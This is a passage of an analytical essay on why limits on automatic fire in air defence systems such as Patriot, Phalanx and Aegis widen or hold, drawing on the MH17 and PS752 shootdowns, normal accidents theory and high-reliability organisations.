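A radar 15 metres above the sea can see a missile flying at five metres from about 25 kilometres away. On these assumptions, a crew could check one missile at either speed, or five at the slower speed, but not five at the faster speed. The number of missiles is therefore a better argument for automatic fire than speed alone. It justifies having an automatic mode and using it during a raid, but it does not explain why a crew would leave it on between raids or use it against aircraft, which are slower.

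Bode and Watts call the argument something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the stated need for faster reactions itself pushes armed forces to automate. This is only partly fair, since the enemy controls how fast its missiles fly, though the defender does choose what equipment to buy. A longer-range radar gives the crew time to check, while a faster launcher helps only if the time it saves isn't used for something else.

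### How practice sets a norm

Bode and Watts define a norm as an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. They describe a norm that no government announced. In their account, software upgrades left crews with a small but very difficult role, and armed forces around the world kept fielding such systems. This practice had already set a low standard for human control by the time diplomats in Geneva began to discuss the subject.

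They tested this idea in two ways. First, they used the catalogue, which covers 11 short-range systems, 11 area defences and six ballistic missile defences, operated by at least 60 states. For each system they looked for upgrades, automated functions, response time and the number of targets it can track at once, using the last two as rough measures of how little the crew can do. Second, they studied the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and three airliner losses in detail to see what the operators knew and how long they had to act.

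The catalogue is better evidence of what the weapons can do than of how crews use them. Much of it comes from manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret, so a system may have an automatic function that its crew never uses. The entries for Goalkeeper and Crotale give only one response time each, which cannot show a trend. Gradual widening also fits some systems badly, because Phalanx and its contemporaries could already fire automatically when they entered service around 1980, which left little for later upgrades to automate.

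The best evidence for a norm comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty. It wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", because they fire at munitions rather than people, in fairly controlled surroundings, and a person can override them. Acceptance by campaigners suggests that automatic air defence has become respectable, but it doesn't show whether people were persuaded by such reasons or merely got used to the weapons.

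### Flights MH17 and PS752

On 17 July 2014 a Buk, a Soviet-designed mobile missile system, shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Dutch-led investigators established that the launcher came from Russia, fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists and then returned to Russia. Russia denies involvement. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, in their absence, of murder and acquitted a third Russian.

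A Buk battery normally has separate radar and command vehicles, but this launcher was working alone in a field. Its crew had no link to civil air traffic data, and Bode and Watts cite experts who think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the previous four weeks, so the crew had reason to expect another. But Ukraine had left the airspace open, and nearly all airlines kept to their usual routes.

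Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. An Iranian crew fired two missiles at it from a Tor-M1, a short-range system, and killed all 176 people on board. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that the unit had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to get permission to fire, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had failed to realign the radar after moving the launcher, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees.

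Bode and Watts argue that in both cases the operators lacked the information, training or time to judge a target. They object to the term "human error" because it blames operators for failing at a job that designers and commanders had made nearly impossible. Their argument about blame is persuasive, but the cases are weaker evidence for a gradual handover to machines, because nobody has established that either weapon was in automatic mode. Bode and Watts themselves think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused the two.

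Both crews were working apart from the wider radar network, like the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, and both had been told or had learned to expect enemy aircraft or missiles. Bode and Watts also name Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as a similar case, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner in 1983, so the same mistake can happen without an automatic mode.

### Trust in a system that has not failed yet

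Hawley sees the Army's overconfidence in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War as part of a general pattern in which long periods of successful operation make crews complacent, and they stop making checks they would otherwise make.

A little statistics shows why a quiet record is so misleading. Suppose a system has handled n friendly aircraft without one mistake. The highest error rate p that is still consistent with this record, at the usual 95 percent standard, solves:

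(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p of about 3/n. After 1,000 friendly aircraft and no errors, the true rate could still be three in 1,000. Over the 41,000 coalition flights of 2003, that rate would have produced 123 errors. Ruling out a rate of one error in 41,000 flights would take about 123,000 flights without a mistake. Few crews see nearly that many, and a few years without an accident will seem like proof of a low error rate long before there is enough evidence.

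Trust in a weapon does not fully explain why its limits widen. Limits on Patriot narrowed after it failed in 2003, but the American military moved Phalanx ashore in 2005, into airspace full of its own helicopters. The gun had already hit an American battleship in 1991, and a Japanese crew had shot down an American jet with one in 1996. The military put stopping enemy mortars, which were killing soldiers, ahead of the gun's record.

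Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, raises a different objection in *Machine Failing*. Army testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft. Ding instead blames how late the Pentagon lets operators try new software.

He gives an example from the development of Aegis in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used earlier systems in the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so operators had to work it out by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes reported a climbing airliner as descending.

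Ding's counterexample is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its programs with constant feedback from users. Its planning tool began to fail under the load of the 2021 Kabul airlift, for which the military planned and directed 2,627 flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this is one success over 17 days. The software also planned flights rather than firing missiles. The case suggests better development can catch faults sooner, but is weak evidence about whether commanders would then keep tighter limits.

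### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow offers a more pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1999). He argues that major accidents become almost inevitable when a system's parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw (complexity) and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling).

His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Scharre retells it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 paper for the American think tank CNAS. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes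 and the open one after two hours and 20 minutes.

Perrow's theory is about accidents rather than why commanders loosen limits, but it explains how an autonomy envelope can be wider in practice than anyone intended, as Patriot's was in 2003. Perrow also argues that adding safeguards can create new kinds of accident, because each one adds complexity. For example, the order to put Patriot launchers on standby was meant to get them ready, but it had the effect of an order to fire.

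The Vincennes may also have had an accident of this type. A later reconstruction suggests that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 to match the number used by the frigate Sides, and that 4474 then went to an American aircraft descending to land on a carrier. When the crew asked about 4474, they would have received data on the American aircraft instead of the airliner. Ding replies that even if this happened, the hazard was predictable and an alert whenever a track number changed would have dealt with it.

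This reply points to the main difficulty with Perrow's theory, which is that almost no safety record would count against it. Any accident can look inevitable afterwards, and a system without one may not have had its accident yet. The theory also offers little guidance on which faults to fix. The clock error at Dhahran and Patriot's poor IFF were both known problems with possible remedies. Hawley, who calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents, adds that specialists can predict quite well what kinds of error a system will produce, but not when or how often.

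In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) answered the pessimists with a study of aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets in crowded, dangerous conditions with remarkably few disasters. Researchers in this tradition credit habits such as deferring to whoever knows most, studying small failures and moving authority up or down as the situation requires. If they are right, an organisation could operate a weapon safely even with wide limits on automatic fire.

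Hawley thinks Patriot units have never met this standard. He adds that several organisations that do meet it had to create subcultures that put them at odds with their parent service. Patriot crews change jobs too often to build such a culture. Ding objects that researchers have mostly studied carriers outside combat, where safety does not have to compete with stopping an attack. The Gettysburg shot down a jet from the carrier it was protecting, so good habits on a flight deck do not automatically extend to the air defence ship protecting it.

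Giving experienced operators more freedom can also cause accidents. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain routinely ran its steering system in a backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automation. That mode removed built-in safeguards, and in August 2017 confusion over the controls led to a collision that killed ten sailors.

### Widening as a deliberate choice

Officials generally say that people remain in charge because they decide when and how an automatic weapon operates. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a human authorised every release of weapons in British operations, including from Phalanx. When a gun like Phalanx is in automatic mode, authorisation can only mean switching that mode on. The same wording therefore covers both a gun that fires once on command and one that fires at every target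 that meets its criteria.

Since 1987, according to Bode and Watts, American law has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". They take the law to cover Patriot. The written limit has not changed since Congress wrote it, but nobody defined an affirmative decision, and Hawley writes that officials and users considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

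CNA makes a better argument for the official view. It extends its point about the F/A-18 shootdown to autonomous weapons in general, arguing that human control works best when it covers the whole targeting process. Its example is Afghanistan, where from 2009 the international force studied normal civilian activity before planning an operation. CNA's analysis suggests that such measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the mission. Nathan Wood, writing in a journal of military ethics, similarly argues that critics should judge a weapon's reliability together with the institutions around it. By this standard, an Aegis captain who tests firing rules against local air traffic has more control than a lieutenant who approves a symbol on a screen.

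That only helps if the institutions do the work, which the Army failed to do with Patriot before 2003. The Pentagon's directive exempts supervised air defences from senior review, so a service may deliberately widen their limits without anyone outside it having examined the change.

Officials also argue that automation can be safer than people, and some critics of autonomous weapons partly agree. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two of his own Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes handing such decisions to machines in ground combat, though he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. Phalanx at sea fits that description, but the airspace over Iraq in 2003 did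 not, because missing IFF codes and poorly placed corridors meant that much of its planned structure did not work in practice.

### Limits that held

Nearly all the evidence for these explanations comes from accidents. Bode and Watts included Aegis, Buk and Tor in their catalogue partly because those systems had shot down airliners, though they added Phalanx and Iron Dome because others considered them unproblematic. Three of Ding's four cases are accidents. Crews that kept tight limits and shot down nobody by mistake are rarely investigated, so outsiders know little about them.

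South Korea's sentry guns on the border with the North are often cited. Press reports said one model, Samsung's SGR-A1, had an automatic mode, while the company said it could not fire without human approval. If the company was right, the limit held, but several explanations would predict that. Soldiers have time to decide, because a person takes more than five minutes to walk 500 metres, and a mistaken shot on that border could start a war.

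Nuclear warning is a better test of whether short decision times force governments to automate, because time is short there too. In September 1983 a Soviet computer showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to respond to a real attack, yet they still had a person assess the warning. Short decision times do not force governments to automate when a false alarm could do more harm than a late response. In air defence a late response is usually more harmful, since a missed missile can sink a ship.

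Some upgrades have also given operators more information or control. Thales, which makes Crotale, added a thermal camera to Finland's systems, and a sales manager said it lets the crew tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which radar cannot do. An upgrade to Goalkeeper reportedly let operators track fast boats manually. These claims come largely from sellers, but they conflict with the steady decline in the human role that Bode and Watts describe.

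The best-documented narrowing is the Air Force's decision in 2003 to approve every Patriot shot itself, which was still in force in 2017. A loss of trust can explain the decision, but attack speed cannot, because ballistic missiles had not slowed down. The restriction also did little to weaken defences at the time, since Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Ukraine, which faces ballistic missile attacks, runs Patriot in automatic mode against them.
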